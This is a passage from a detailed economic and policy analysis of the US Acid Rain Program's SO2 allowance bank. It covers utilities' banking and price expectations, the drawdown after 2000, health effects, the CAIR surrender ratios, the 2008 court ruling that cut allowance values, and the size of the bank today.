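Rousse and Sévi (2006), in *Banking behavior under uncertainty*, extended the data to 2001 through 2004 and again found a relationship between banking and the uncertainty a utility faced. The insurance motive is plausible, and other evidence makes it likely that most companies kept some reserve, but the two studies do not show how much of the bank insurance explains.

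By 2001 some states had opened their electricity markets to competition, which allows a rough check on the role of state regulation. If regulation had been the main reason to keep allowances, private utilities in those states should have held smaller reserves than those elsewhere. Rousse and Sévi found almost no difference. Only utilities owned by cooperatives held noticeably less in the deregulated states. However, the change was still recent, so reserves left over from the 1990s could hide an effect.

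### Mistaken price expectations

How many allowances a company should save depends on the price it expects. Suppose a utility in early 1996, when allowances sold for about $80, could cut one more ton of emissions for $120. If it expected the price to stay near $80, the cut would look wasteful. If it knew the price would reach about $200 in 1999, it would make the cut and keep the allowance, because $120 plus three years' interest is only about $135.

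Chen (2025), in *Identifying Beliefs in Continuous-Action Dynamic Models*, estimated the allowance prices utilities expected by comparing what they did with what they would have done under different expectations. A utility that expects a higher price next year will burn cleaner coal and buy more allowances, or sell fewer. The utilities underestimated how much the price would move, so they adjusted too slowly when conditions changed. These errors raised the average utility's compliance costs by an amount equal to 11.2 percent of its profits. The paper's 2018 draft estimated the loss at around 10 percent of profits over the first five years.

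According to the draft, the errors arose because utilities paid too much attention to past allowance prices and too little to the coal and electricity markets, which were driving the price. They therefore expected a flatter price path than the one that occurred. Smaller utilities and those that faced less competition expected the flattest paths. Over the years, utilities' forecasts moved closer to what the available data supported. During the same period, many utilities shifted compliance decisions from engineers to people with trading experience. Executives, regulators and brokers who spoke to Chen about the early years recalled utilities wondering "how is there going to be a market".

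In the draft, a formula that includes a time trend accounts for 56 percent of the variation in the price a year ahead between 1993 and 1999, while a formula with the current price alone accounts for 3 percent. Nobody could have estimated that trend in 1996, so Chen also compared the utilities' expectations with forecasts based only on the prices known in each year. The utilities' expectations gradually approached these forecasts.

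Trading records are another weak point, because utilities could delay reporting trades. EPA staff told Chen that about a quarter of trades may be missing. Chen adjusted the estimates for this, but assumed that the missing trades were random.

A utility that expects the allowance price to stay flat saves too few allowances when the price is about to rise, as it was in 1996, and too many when it is about to fall. The high price forecasts of 1993 were a different mistake, which left some companies with scrubbers and large surpluses. Mistaken expectations could therefore have made some companies save too much and others too little in the same year.

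The sample also excludes some of the utilities that saved the most allowances. It omits public utilities such as TVA and private ones that had fitted scrubbers to all their high-sulfur coal units. Chen's results describe the companies that had to keep making decisions about coal and allowances after 1995, for which price expectations mattered most.

### Firm-level evidence and the efficient total

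Ellerman and Montero concluded that firms use banking "in a rational and predictable way". The evidence on individual companies partly supports this. Utilities prepared for 2000 and did not use their allowances as soon as they received them. Chen's results are harder to reconcile with the claim, because utilities that could have made better forecasts from published prices were not using the information they had.

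A bank of roughly the right size is still possible, because the efficient size of the total bank in Ellerman and Montero's simulations hardly depends on the price. Many of the losses also cancel out across the industry. If a utility sold an allowance for $80 in 1996 and the buyer kept it until it was worth $200, the seller's loss was the buyer's gain. Bad forecasts could therefore cost a utility a substantial part of its profits while the industry as a whole lost much less.

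The published version of Toyama's model conflicts with Ellerman and Montero on the size of the bank. Toyama discounts future costs at about 5.3 percent a year, and the simulations imply that companies saved too few allowances. At a similar rate of 5 percent, Ellerman and Montero's model gives an efficient bank of 10.2 million allowances, which would make the actual 11.65 million somewhat too large. Ellerman and Montero's estimate, with the uncertainty they attach to it, is still the better guide to the total. Toyama's result reversed between versions, and the simulations stop in 2003 and leave out some of the industry.

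The stronger objection is that the size of the total bank is a poor measure of waste. In Toyama's simulations, removing trading costs saves $814 million, and a constant tax saves $773 million. The tax makes every company face the same cost per ton but does not improve the timing of cuts, so about 95 percent of the possible saving comes from having the right companies make the cuts and only about 5 percent from better timing. Even a bank of the efficient size could have left most of that $814 million unsaved.

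## How the bank was spent after 2000

Companies began to draw down the bank in 2000, when the tighter limit took effect, by using banked allowances to cover emissions above the number issued for the year. The law set no limit on how many banked allowances a company could use at once, so critics feared that a large bank would lead to a burst of pollution.

### The most that companies could have emitted in 2000

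EPA adds the allowances carried over from earlier years to the new ones to find the most that the industry could legally emit. For 2000 the sum was

11.61 million banked + 9.97 million issued = 21.58 million tons

Without the program, plants would have emitted only about 16 or 17 million tons in 2000. Ellerman's *Lessons from Phase 2 Compliance with the U.S. Acid Rain Program* estimates 16.9 million for 2001. The program therefore did not require any cuts from the industry as a whole in 2000. Companies had enough allowances to turn off every scrubber, go back to high-sulfur coal, and still have about 5 million left.

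Companies could not have done this for long, because the remaining 5 million allowances and the 9.55 million issued for 2001 would have covered only about 14.6 million tons. They would have used up the bank within two years and had to cut emissions to about 9.5 million tons in 2002.

Power plants in the program emitted 11.20 million tons in 2000 and used about a tenth of the bank. Using an allowance costs its owner money even if EPA gave it away, because the owner could have sold it. In 2000 an allowance sold for at least twice what it cost to remove a ton with a scrubber that was already built, so a company that turned its scrubber off would have lost at least $65 on every extra ton it emitted.

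If every company had tried to use its allowances at once, the price would have fallen toward zero, because nobody would have needed to cut emissions. But by 2002 the industry would have had to cut more than 7 million tons a year. On Ellerman and Montero's cost curve, the last of those tons would have cost about $190 to eliminate. Under the Hotelling rule, people would have bought cheap allowances in 2000 to keep for 2002, and the price would have risen until cutting emissions was worthwhile again.

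This protection depends on holders trusting that their allowances will remain valid. Ellerman and Montero point out that if a new, lower cap canceled the old allowances, holders would try to use them beforehand, and emissions would rise in the last years of the old cap.

### Drawdown from 2000 to 2007

EPA's yearly reports give these accounts (figures in millions):

| Year | Allowances issued | Tons emitted | Change in the bank | Bank at year's end |
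|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 9.97 | 11.20 | −1.23 | 10.38 |
| 2001 | 9.55 | 10.63 | −1.08 | 9.30 |
| 2002 | 9.54 | 10.19 | −0.65 | 8.65 |
| 2003 | 9.54 | 10.60 | −1.05 | 7.59 |
| 2004 | 9.54 | 10.26 | −0.72 | 6.86 |
| 2005 | 9.54 | 10.22 | −0.68 | 6.16 |
| 2006 | 9.54 | 9.39 | +0.15 | 6.26 |
| 2007 | 9.54 | 8.93 | +0.61 | 6.84 |

The number of allowances for 2002 is calculated from the bank balances and emissions. EPA corrected some balances after the end of the year, by up to 50,000 allowances.

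The bank shrank in each of the first six years after 2000, by a total of 5.45 million allowances (47 percent), or an average of 0.91 million a year. At that pace it would have lasted until about 2012.

Total emissions from the power industry were lower in each of these years than in any year of Phase I. They had peaked at 13.1 million tons in 1998, when most plants were still outside the program. The largest drop, 1.25 million tons, came in 2000, when companies also started to use the bank. Ellerman attributes the whole drop to lower emission rates, mostly from plants switching to cleaner coal. Plants burned more fuel that year, which by itself would have raised emissions by about 0.14 million tons.

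Much of the new abatement came from units that joined the program in 2000. Ellerman, Joskow and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Phase II Compliance with Title IV* that these units cut their emissions by 1.1 million tons in their first year, and by only 0.3 million more over the next two. Before 2000, emitting an extra ton cost them nothing unless another rule forbade it. Once each ton used up an allowance, their owners had a reason to make all the cheap cuts at once. As a group, these units emitted about as much in 2000 as their allowances covered, so they hardly needed the bank.

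The units that had been in the program since 1995 used most of the banked allowances. Their allocation fell by 56 percent in 2000, but their emissions fell by only 8 percent. In 2001 they emitted 4.04 million tons and received 2.91 million allowances, so they accounted for about three-quarters of that year's drawdown. The share is approximate because Ellerman counted 9.11 million allowances for 2001, fewer than EPA's 9.55 million.

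Some companies had far more allowances than they needed and others had too few, so many changed hands. In 2000, unrelated organizations transferred 12.7 million allowances to each other, ten times that year's drawdown of the bank. Ellerman and colleagues found that brokers and traders handled about two-thirds of such transfers, and that some holders lent allowances and were repaid later with extra allowances as interest. The ban on borrowing did not prevent these loans because the lenders had already banked the allowances.

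The drawdown of the bank ended in 2006, when emissions fell by 830,000 tons. Coal units accounted for about 590,000 tons of the drop and oil units for 215,000. EPA's *Acid Rain and Related Programs 2006 Progress Report* gives three likely reasons: lower energy demand, high oil prices, and early preparation for a tighter cap. In 2007 emissions fell by another 450,000 tons, although plants burned 3.6 percent more fuel. EPA's *Acid Rain and Related Programs 2007 Progress Report* credits the whole decline to coal units with scrubbers.

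Emissions in 2007 were just below 8.95 million tons, the program's final cap, which would apply from 2010, and 59 percent of the original bank was still unused.

### Slower spending than the model predicted

Ellerman and Montero's model, which had matched the growth of the bank so closely, predicted a faster drawdown (figures in millions):

| Year | Model with original assumptions | Model with actual interest rates | Observed, by Ellerman and Montero's count | Observed, by EPA's accounts |
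|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 2001 | 1.60 | 1.43 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 2002 | 1.48 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Total | 4.79 | 4.35 | 3.21 | 2.96 |

Ellerman and Montero also give a total of 3.7 million in their introduction, which does not match their own yearly figures. EPA's accounts show that the bank held 11,607,955 allowances at the end of 1999 and 8,646,818 at the end of 2002, so companies used 2,961,137, or about a quarter. The higher totals may come from a narrower count of the allowances issued, like the one in Ellerman's figures for 2001.

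About half of the gap between the model and EPA's accounts comes from the number of allowances issued. The model assumes 9.39 million a year. EPA exceeded that by 0.58 million in 2000, including 0.42 million one-time credits for earlier emission cuts, and by about 0.15 million in each of the next two years. Companies therefore needed fewer banked allowances to cover their emissions.

Comparing emissions avoids this problem. Companies emitted 11.20 million tons in 2000, slightly more than the 11.10 million the model implies. But their emissions were 0.36 million tons below the model's figure in 2001 and 0.68 million below it in 2002.

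Lower interest rates explain part of this, because they make it cheaper to hold allowances. The inflation-adjusted rate on safe government bonds dropped from about 4.0 percent in 2000 to 2.75 percent in 2002. When Ellerman and Montero put the actual rates into their model, the predicted drawdown for the three years fell by 0.44 million allowances, about a quarter of the gap.

They think that companies also came to expect a greater need for allowances later, for three reasons:

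- Counterfactual emissions had grown much faster since 1993 than forecasters expected.
- Natural gas prices rose in the summer of 2000 and went much higher during California's electricity crisis that winter, so companies could expect to burn more coal.
- Members of Congress had proposed to lower the SO2 cap by about two-thirds, and George W. Bush had expressed sympathy for the idea during his 2000 presidential campaign. If companies could use their old allowances under the new cap, those allowances would become more valuable.

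Nobody measured these expectations. Ellerman and Montero infer them from the slow drawdown that they are trying to explain.

Other evidence also suggests that companies in 2001 thought they would need more allowances. Allowance prices averaged $185 that year, well above the 2000 level. Companies also made larger cuts than planned. The model implies abatement of about 5.5 million tons in 2001, while Ellerman estimates that the actual figure was 6.3 million.

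The explanation fits 2002 less well. Companies drew down the bank least that year, but the allowance price fell back to about $130 by the end of the year. If companies had been saving allowances because they expected a shortage, the price should have stayed high. Conditions in the electricity market probably did more to keep 2002 emissions low, since nuclear plants ran more that year than in 2003.

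New gas plants also reduced the need for allowances because they emitted very little SO2 and replaced some coal generation. Ellerman estimates that without them, emissions in 2001 would have been about 500,000 tons higher, which would have raised that year's drawdown by almost half. By the end of 2003, according to Ellerman and colleagues, the new plants had avoided about 800,000 tons of emissions and lowered the allowance price by about $20.

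Ellerman and colleagues call the drawdown through 2002 "reasonably optimal", which is generous. On the original assumptions, the bank should have fallen to about 6.6 million allowances by the end of 2002, but it still held 8.65 million. Changed expectations can justify the difference, but they could justify almost any rate of use. The evidence that there was no rush to use the bank is much firmer, because it rests only on EPA's accounts.

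### High gas prices in 2003

Emissions rose only once during the drawdown, from 10.19 million tons in 2002 to 10.60 million in 2003. EPA's *Acid Rain Program 2003 Progress Report* (2004) attributes the increase mainly to fuel prices. For power plants, the price of natural gas rose 55 percent, oil 34 percent, and coal only about 1 percent. The summer was also hotter than normal in much of the country, and nuclear plants produced less.

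Power companies responded by generating about 9 percent less electricity from gas, 2 percent more from coal and 25 percent more from oil. Coal plants emitted about as much SO2 per unit of fuel as in 2002, but they burned about 3 percent more coal. The extra coal accounted for close to three-quarters of the increase in emissions, and oil plants accounted for the rest.

Companies covered the 2003 increase in emissions with banked allowances. The bank fell by 1.05 million allowances, compared with 0.65 million the year before. Without a bank, companies would have had to cut emissions by another 400,000 tons within the year, even though scrubbers take years to build and natural gas, the cleaner fuel, had just become expensive. The price of an allowance would probably have risen sharply. It did rise from about $130 to $215 over 2003, but the prospect of a tighter cap may have contributed.

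The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, drew attention to the 3.9 percent rise in emissions and to the diseases that fine particles cause. EPA officials attributed the increase to trading and banking, according to CBS News. That is compatible with an explanation based on fuel prices, which gave companies a reason to emit more, as their banked allowances permitted.

The episode shows that some reserve is useful, but it does not justify one as large as the industry held. At the start of 2003, the bank was more than 20 times the increase in emissions.

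### Health and acid rain

By drawing down the bank, companies emitted 5.45 million tons more SO2 from 2000 to 2005 than the yearly allowances alone would have permitted. The harm depends on how these tons compare with the ones that companies avoided in the 1990s. Burtraw and Mansur (1999), in *The Effects of Trading and Banking in the SO2 Allowance Market*, made this comparison with a computer model that follows sulfur from power plants through the air to the ground and to people's lungs.

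They simulated the program with and without banking in 1995 and 2005. In the version without banking, companies had no reason to build 21 of the Phase I scrubbers. Burtraw and Mansur also moved the bonus allowances for scrubbers to the years when companies would have used them, so that the comparison would show the effect of banking and not of a larger number of allowances. Their results for five states and the country were:

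| | Emissions, 1995 (thousand tons) | Emissions, 2005 | Sulfur deposition, 1995 (kg per hectare) | Sulfur deposition, 2005 | Health benefit, 1995 ($ million) | Health benefit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | −122 | +268 | −1.4 | +1.0 | +161 | −112 |
| Tennessee | −299 | −52 | −1.1 | +0.3 | +187 | −76 |
| Illinois | 0 | +93 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +182 | −195 |
| Pennsylvania | −129 | +74 | −1.2 | +0.4 | +460 | −159 |
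| New York | −18 | −1 | −0.8 | +0.3 | +493 | −172 |
| United States | −860 | +455 | | | +4,067 | −2,116 |

Sulfur deposition is the amount of sulfur that reaches the ground, in rain or as dry particles. Banking hardly changed emissions in New York but clearly changed deposition there, because much of the sulfur that lands in the state comes from plants farther west.

The benefits in 1995 were about twice the costs in 2005 because companies spent the bank more slowly than they built it. The harm per ton was nearly the same in both years: about $4,730 in 1995 ($4,067 million ÷ 860,000 tons) and $4,650 in 2005 ($2,116 million ÷ 455,000 tons). This is because the model assumes that harm to health rises in proportion to the concentration of pollution.

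Moving a ton of emissions from 1995 to 2005 delayed the harm without changing it much. At a 4 percent discount rate, $4,650 of harm in 2005 equals about $3,140 in 1995, so the ten-year delay gained about $1,600 per ton. The gain disappears if illness in 2005 counts as much as illness in 1995. Toyama's estimate of the health benefit from banking also depends on discounting.

Burtraw and Mansur's figure of 860,000 tons for 1995 is probably too low. Companies left 3.44 million allowances unused that year, or about 2.1 million excluding the scrubber bonuses. Even if some of that surplus would have existed anyway, companies would probably have emitted much more without a reason to save allowances. The model's projection for 2005 was closer, at 9.99 million tons of emissions against an actual 10.22 million.

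For lakes and forests, timing may matter more, since soils and water do not respond in simple proportion to each year's deposition. According to EPA's *Acid Rain Program 2005 Progress Report* (2006), the amount of sulfate falling in rain and snow from 2003 to 2005, while companies were spending the bank, was 36 percent lower in the Northeast and 32 percent lower in the Midwest than from 1989 to 1991. Burtraw and Mansur's figures for 2005 indicate that deposition in those years would have been lower still without a bank.

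### Where the emissions fell

People in the Northeast worried more about where plants would emit SO2 than about when. Wind carries pollution from the Midwest toward New York and New England, and nothing in the program stopped Midwestern plants from buying allowances instead of cutting emissions. New York's attorney general sued EPA in 1993 to restrict sales. In 1998 the Long Island Lighting Company agreed with the state not to sell allowances for use in 15 states that New York blamed for its acid rain.

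Most of the cuts nevertheless took place in the Midwest. Ellerman and colleagues found that eight states, from Missouri to Pennsylvania, accounted for 77 percent of national abatement and about 55 percent of emissions. The main reason is that a scrubber is cheaper per ton where it removes more sulfur dioxide. If owning one costs $6 million a year whatever it removes, the cost is about $160 per ton at a unit where it removes 36,700 tons and $600 per ton where it removes 10,000. The best places for scrubbers are therefore large units that burn high-sulfur coal, and most of these were in the Midwest. Of the 34 scrubbers that companies added because of the program, 29 were in the eight states.

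The same region received much of the pollution from the drawdown. Nearly all of the older units, which used about three-quarters of the banked allowances in 2001, were east of the Mississippi River. In Burtraw and Mansur's simulation, banking raised Kentucky's emissions in 2005 by more than twice as much as it had lowered them in 1995. Tennessee's emissions were lower with banking in both years because of its scrubbers. Banking therefore moved some emissions between states as well as delaying them.

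Burtraw and Mansur estimated the effects of trading and banking separately. Trading raised emissions in parts of the Ohio Valley, but it slightly reduced sulfur deposition in New York and produced national health benefits worth $566 million in 1995 and $124 million in 2005. On average, trading moved emissions away from densely populated areas.

The health gain is a prediction from a model that assumes companies make every trade that would lower their costs. The gain from actual trading may have been smaller. Ellerman found that about 60 percent of the units that joined in 2000 received more allowances than they would have needed even without cutting emissions. Their surplus went mostly to other units that joined that year and were east of the Mississippi. If the buyers used these allowances instead of cutting emissions, the trades shifted some emissions to more densely populated areas.

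EPA (2002) found no significant shift in the geographic distribution of emissions between 1990 and 2001. Over that period, emissions fell by 49 percent in Ohio, 47 percent in Indiana and 22 percent in Pennsylvania, the three states that had emitted the most.

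## What later rule changes did to banked allowances

When the drawdown ended in 2006, companies still held about 6 million banked allowances. Under the 1990 law, each one covered a ton of SO2 in any later year. But its price depended on whether companies could also use it to comply with newer, stricter rules. Between the end of 2003 and 2012, the price rose from about $215 to more than $1,200 and then fell below $1, although Congress never changed the cap.

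### A tighter cap that used the old allowances

In the 1990s, medical researchers found that the fine particles that form from SO2 are far more harmful than lawmakers had thought in 1990. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, put the program's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, more than 95 percent of them from better health, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. With benefits so far above costs, a lower cap seemed worthwhile, but the 1990 law gave EPA no power to lower it. In early 2002, President George W. Bush asked Congress to lower the cap, and the bill died in committee in March 2005.

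EPA meanwhile turned to the part of the Clean Air Act that requires every state to stop its pollution sources from contributing significantly to violations of air quality standards in other states. The agency signed a proposed rule on December 17, 2003, according to the record for EPA's *Interstate Air Quality* (2003), and issued the final Clean Air Interstate Rule (CAIR) on March 10, 2005. The SO2 limits covered 23 eastern states and the District of Columbia, which accounted for about 90 percent of power plants' SO2 emissions.

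Power plants in these states received about 7.3 million of the 8.95 million Acid Rain allowances due each year from 2010. EPA wanted to halve the emissions that those allowances permitted in 2010 and to cut them by 65 percent from 2015. Instead of creating a new kind of SO2 allowance, it raised the number of existing ones that a plant had to surrender per ton. In the final rule, EPA set these ratios by the year for which it had issued the allowance:

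| Allowance issued for | Tons it covered under CAIR | Allowances needed per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 or earlier | 1 | 1 |
| 2010 to 2014 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2015 or later | 0.35 | 2.86 |

The hypothetical unit emits 20,000 tons in 2010 and receives 12,000 allowances for that year, which cover only 6,000 tons. To cover the other 14,000 tons, the owner can surrender 14,000 allowances saved from before 2010 or buy 28,000 new ones. An allowance from 1997 is therefore worth twice as much as one from 2010.

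### Why EPA protected the old bank

EPA gave two main reasons for accepting old allowances at full value. Companies would cut emissions before 2010 if they could use the saved allowances afterwards, so emissions would decline gradually toward the new cap. The agency also feared that companies would otherwise use up their allowances before the new rule started.

EPA made companies surrender extra allowances after 2010 because it expected the Acid Rain market to collapse if it simply added a second, stricter limit. In its model, power plants nationwide would then emit about 4.8 million tons in 2010, while companies received 8.95 million allowances, or 86 percent more than they needed. The allowance price would fall to zero, so plants outside the CAIR states would have no reason to limit their emissions under the Acid Rain Program and would emit about 260,000 tons more, an increase of 29 percent.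 EPA added that companies had invested billions of dollars in controls and allowances, and would be less willing to invest in future trading programs if the market collapsed.

Environmental groups worried about the size of the bank. The 6.86 million allowances companies held at the end of 2004 would cover almost two years of emissions at the new regional cap of 3.65 million tons. In its comments on the proposal, the Clean Air Task Force (CATF) asked EPA to keep a ratio of three allowances per ton and place "reasonable restrictions" on the use of banked ones. The final ratio was 2.86, and EPA put no restrictions on the bank.

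EPA considered restricting banked allowances through flow control, which it already applied to nitrogen oxide allowances. When the bank exceeded a set share of the cap, some banked allowances lost part of their value for that year. EPA decided against it for three reasons. Companies learned only a few months in advance whether the discount would apply, so they could not tell what a saved allowance would be worth. Large companies could avoid much of the discount by moving allowances between accounts, but small companies could not. And flow control did not directly limit emissions over short periods, although that was its purpose.

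### Saving before one rule change and spending before another

Suppose that in 2006 a company can cut one more ton for $400, and expects that under a new cap the last ton will cost $1,000 to cut in 2010. At 4 percent interest, $400 grows to $468 in four years. Whether the early cut pays depends on what the new rule lets the saved allowance cover:

| Treatment of a 2006 allowance in 2010 | Value in 2010 | Gain from cutting early |
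|---|---|---|
| Covers one ton | $1,000 | $532 |
| Covers half a ton | $500 | $32 |
| Not accepted | $0 | −$468 |

In the first case the company cuts its emissions and keeps the allowance. Other companies do the same, so fewer allowances are for sale and the price in 2006 rises toward $855, which is $1,000 discounted over four years. Under the Hotelling rule, announcing a tighter cap for 2010 raises the price years beforehand, provided that old allowances will still count.

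In the third case, nobody has a reason to hold an allowance past 2009. Companies would cancel emission cuts that cost more than the falling allowance price and use their banked allowances while they still could. Spread over 2007 to 2009, the 6.26 million allowances banked at the end of 2006 would have permitted about 2.1 million extra tons a year, equal to 22 percent of what plants emitted in 2006. Ellerman and Montero had warned of this kind of rush.

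### The price rise and the scrubbers

Schmalensee and Stavins give most of the prices after 2003:

| Date | Price per allowance |
|---|---|
| End of 2003 | about $215 |
| 2004 auction | $273 |
| 2005 auction | $703 |
| Peak, 2005 | more than $1,200 |
| 2008 auction | $390 |
| July 11, 2008, before the court ruling | $315 |
| July 11, 2008, after the ruling | $115 |
| 2009 auction | $70 |
| 2012 auction | $0.56 |

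The market hardly reacted to Bush's bill in 2002, which Schmalensee and Stavins take as a sign that few people expected it to pass. But EPA could adopt CAIR without Congress. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute the rise in allowance prices between the 2004 and 2005 auctions to companies expecting the stricter cap, under which they could use their banked allowances.

But the rule alone probably cannot explain the peak. Even if holders had wanted a return of only 4 percent a year, a price of $1,200 in late 2005 would have implied more than $1,400 in 2010, far above the cost per ton of most scrubbers. Several temporary problems occurred in the same year. Track failures in May on the two railroads that carry Powder River Basin coal interrupted deliveries to the Midwest, and by December low-sulfur coal there cost three times as much as a year earlier. Some companies switched to higher-sulfur eastern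 coal and needed more allowances. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita damaged oil refineries and natural gas production in August and September.

A large bank should have softened these shocks, as it did in 2003. But Schmalensee and Stavins, citing *Designing a US Market for CO2* (Parsons, Ellerman and Feilhauer, 2009), note that tax rules and utility regulation limited how many allowances holders offered for sale at any one time. Companies held more than 6 million allowances that year and kept many in their accounts even when the price was $1,200.

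High prices made scrubbers look very profitable. The scrubber in the earlier example, which removes 36,700 tons a year, cost $6 million a year to own. The allowances it freed each year were worth $10.0 million at the 2004 auction price and $25.8 million at the 2005 price. The new scrubbers came too late to cut emissions much in 2005, but they contributed to the drop in 2006 and 2007 that ended the drawdown.

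The price started to fall before most of those scrubbers were running. In December 2005 EPA announced in the *Rule To Reduce Interstate Transport of Fine Particulate Matter and Ozone* (2005) that it would reconsider parts of CAIR, and traders speculated about lawsuits. Gas prices dropped as the Gulf Coast recovered. By 2007 it was also clear that companies would have enough scrubbers and allowances to comply.

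### The court ruling of July 2008

North Carolina and several power companies challenged CAIR in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Schmalensee and Stavins date the suits to June 26, 2006, but the case number, 05-1244, shows that the first petition was filed in 2005. The later date fits a second group of petitions, which companies and states could file within 60 days of EPA's revised rule of April 28, 2006.

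North Carolina objected to CAIR's trading between states. The law required each state to stop its own harmful contribution, but under CAIR a power plant upwind of North Carolina could buy allowances from a distant state and keep emitting. The power companies objected to the surrender ratios, arguing that Congress had defined an allowance as permission to emit one ton and that EPA could not make it worth less.

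The companies' argument depended on the clause in the 1990 law that reserves the power of "the United States" to limit or cancel allowances. EPA took "the United States" to include the agency. Lawmakers had dropped wording from an early House bill that required an act of Congress, but they had also dropped Senate wording that expressly mentioned the authority of EPA's administrator, so the legislative history supports either reading. The companies also relied on a 2003 case in which another appeals court struck down a New York law that took all the proceeds when a New York utility sold allowances to utilities in 14 listed states. The court held that the law interfered with the nationwide market Congress had created.

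On July 11, 2008, the D.C. Circuit threw out the entire rule in *State of North Carolina v. EPA*, finding "more than several fatal flaws." It held that EPA could not set one cap for a whole region without working out what each state had to cut. It also agreed with the power companies that the agency had no authority to limit or cancel Acid Rain allowances.

The allowance price fell from $315 to $115 that day, a paper loss of about $1.4 billion on the 6.84 million allowances banked at the end of 2007. Without CAIR, the original cap was the only remaining trading limit on SO2, and power plants were already emitting less than the 8.95 million tons it would allow from 2010, so the banked allowances added to an existing surplus. The remaining $115 presumably reflected the hope that a new rule would accept old allowances.

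In December 2008 the D.C. Circuit (2008) kept its findings against CAIR but let the rule stay in force until EPA replaced it, to preserve its health benefits in the meantime. The surrender ratios therefore applied from 2010, and owners could use their pre-2010 allowances at one per ton, as EPA had promised. Yet allowances sold for only $70 at the next auction. Companies knew that the arrangement was temporary and that the replacement could not allow unlimited trading between states.

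### New allowances and a price near zero

EPA proposed the replacement in *Federal Implementation Plans To Reduce Interstate Transport of Fine Particulate Matter* (2010) and adopted it in July 2011 as the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule. EPA set an SO2 limit for each state and divided the states into two groups, and plants could trade only within their own group. It issued new allowances for the rule and accepted none of the old ones. A plant covered by both this rule and the Acid Rain Program has to surrender one allowance of each kind for every ton of SO2 it emits. More lawsuits delayed the rule until 2015.

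At the 2012 auction, an Acid Rain allowance that a company could use immediately sold for 56 cents, and one that it could not use for another seven years sold for 12 cents. Under CAIR, which was still in force, emitting a ton of sulfur dioxide required two 2012 allowances, worth $1.12. Operating a scrubber had cost about $65 per ton removed in the 1990s, so the allowance market no longer gave anyone a reason to keep one running. The scrubber that had freed $25.8 million worth of allowances a year at the 2005 price now freed about $20,600 worth.

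EPA had predicted a similar outcome in 2005, with too many allowances and a price of almost zero, if a stricter limit ignored the Acid Rain allowances. Emissions fell to 5.1 million tons in 2010 and kept falling, instead of rising as predicted. Plants did not rush to use old allowances either, probably because the scrubbers already existed and other rules limited what individual plants could emit. The Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which EPA issued in 2011, allow no trading. Schmalensee and Stavins expected them to be so strict that the new SO2 limits would hardly matter in one of the two groups of states.

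The plants in this case had little use for extra allowances, so their behavior doesn't show that companies can be trusted to leave banked allowances unused when those allowances will soon lose their value.

### EPA's record with other banks

EPA has had to decide several times what to do with saved allowances when one program gave way to another:

| Change | Treatment of saved allowances |
|---|---|
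| Acid Rain Phase I to Phase II, 2000 | Each still covered one ton |
| Summer nitrogen oxide program to its CAIR successor, 2009 | Each still covered one ton, and EPA dropped flow control |
| Acid Rain Program to CAIR, 2010 | Those from 2009 or earlier covered one ton, later ones half a ton |
| CAIR to the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, 2015 | Not accepted |
| Good Neighbor Plan for nitrogen oxides, 2023 | EPA would have reduced banks that grew too large |

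According to EPA, the Supreme Court suspended the last of these measures, the Good Neighbor Plan, in June 2024 while lawsuits against it continue.

Arthur Fraas and Nathan Richardson reviewed the transitions up to 2010 in *Banking on Allowances*. Their research institute, Resources for the Future, summarized the paper in *The Mixed History of EPA Management of Banked Emissions Allowances* (2010). According to the summary, EPA had usually tried to preserve the value of banks, and those transitions went reasonably smoothly, but the proposed replacement for CAIR broke with that practice. Fraas and Richardson argued that companies will make fewer early cuts if they expect to lose the allowances they save, and that some may use up their bank before it loses its value.

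If a new program accepts a large bank of old allowances, emissions stay above the new cap until companies have used up the bank, and a stricter cap makes that take longer. Businesses therefore tend to argue for keeping old allowances, and environmental groups for canceling them.

Power Magazine's *The Pitfalls of Pollution Allowance Trading* quotes an estimate that holders of banked SO2 allowances had lost $3 billion, with an allowance now costing "the price of a lottery ticket". Anyone who had bought allowances in 2005 lost money they had spent. Companies that had received theirs free mostly lost a possible gain, which customers would have shared where state regulators passed sales revenue on to them.

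Fraas and Richardson blame inconsistent regulation, but for SO2 the court left EPA few options. The judges had ruled out surrender ratios, EPA's way of lowering the cap while still accepting the old allowances. EPA could have let companies use the old bank at full value in the new program, but a state's plants might then have exceeded the limit the court required. Only Congress clearly had the power to lower the cap and keep the old allowances valid.

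A company deciding in 2004 whether to save an allowance had to guess whether EPA would finish its rule, whether judges would uphold it and what would replace it. EPA promised to honor pre-2010 allowances and did so for five years, but most of their value disappeared before the promise took effect. The risk of rule changes therefore matters at least as much to a holder as the interest rate. Ellerman and Montero's low estimate of that risk used prices only up to 2003, before these events.

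### The bank today

The Acid Rain Program still issues about 8.95 million allowances a year. Its plants emitted 936,000 tons in 2021, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2022), and about 650,000 tons in 2023, which is 7 percent of the cap. Emissions fell another 7 percent in 2024, to roughly 600,000 tons, according to EPA's *Latest Emission Comparisons & Pollution Controls*. More than 8 million allowances go unused each year and are added to the bank.

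A cautious estimate of the bank can start in 2015, when companies no longer had to surrender extra allowances under CAIR:

| Period | Assumption about emissions | Added to the bank (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2020 | As high as in 2010, 5.1 million tons a year | 23 |
| 2021 to 2024 | Figures above, with 2022 similar to 2021 | 33 |
| Total | | 56 |

The true bank is larger because emissions were well below 5.1 million tons for most of 2015 to 2020, and the estimate leaves out allowances companies saved before 2015. If emissions fell in a straight line from 2010 to 2021, the total would be about 73 million. Even the cautious estimate is almost five times the 11.6 million allowances banked at the end of 1999, which seemed large at the time, and would cover more than 90 years of emissions at the 2024 level.

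Companies saved allowances in the 1990s because they expected to need them, but they keep today's because nobody wants to buy them. Nearly all of the current bank is windfall surplus, freed by emission cuts that came from other rules, cheap natural gas and the closure of coal plants, and hardly at all from the allowance price.

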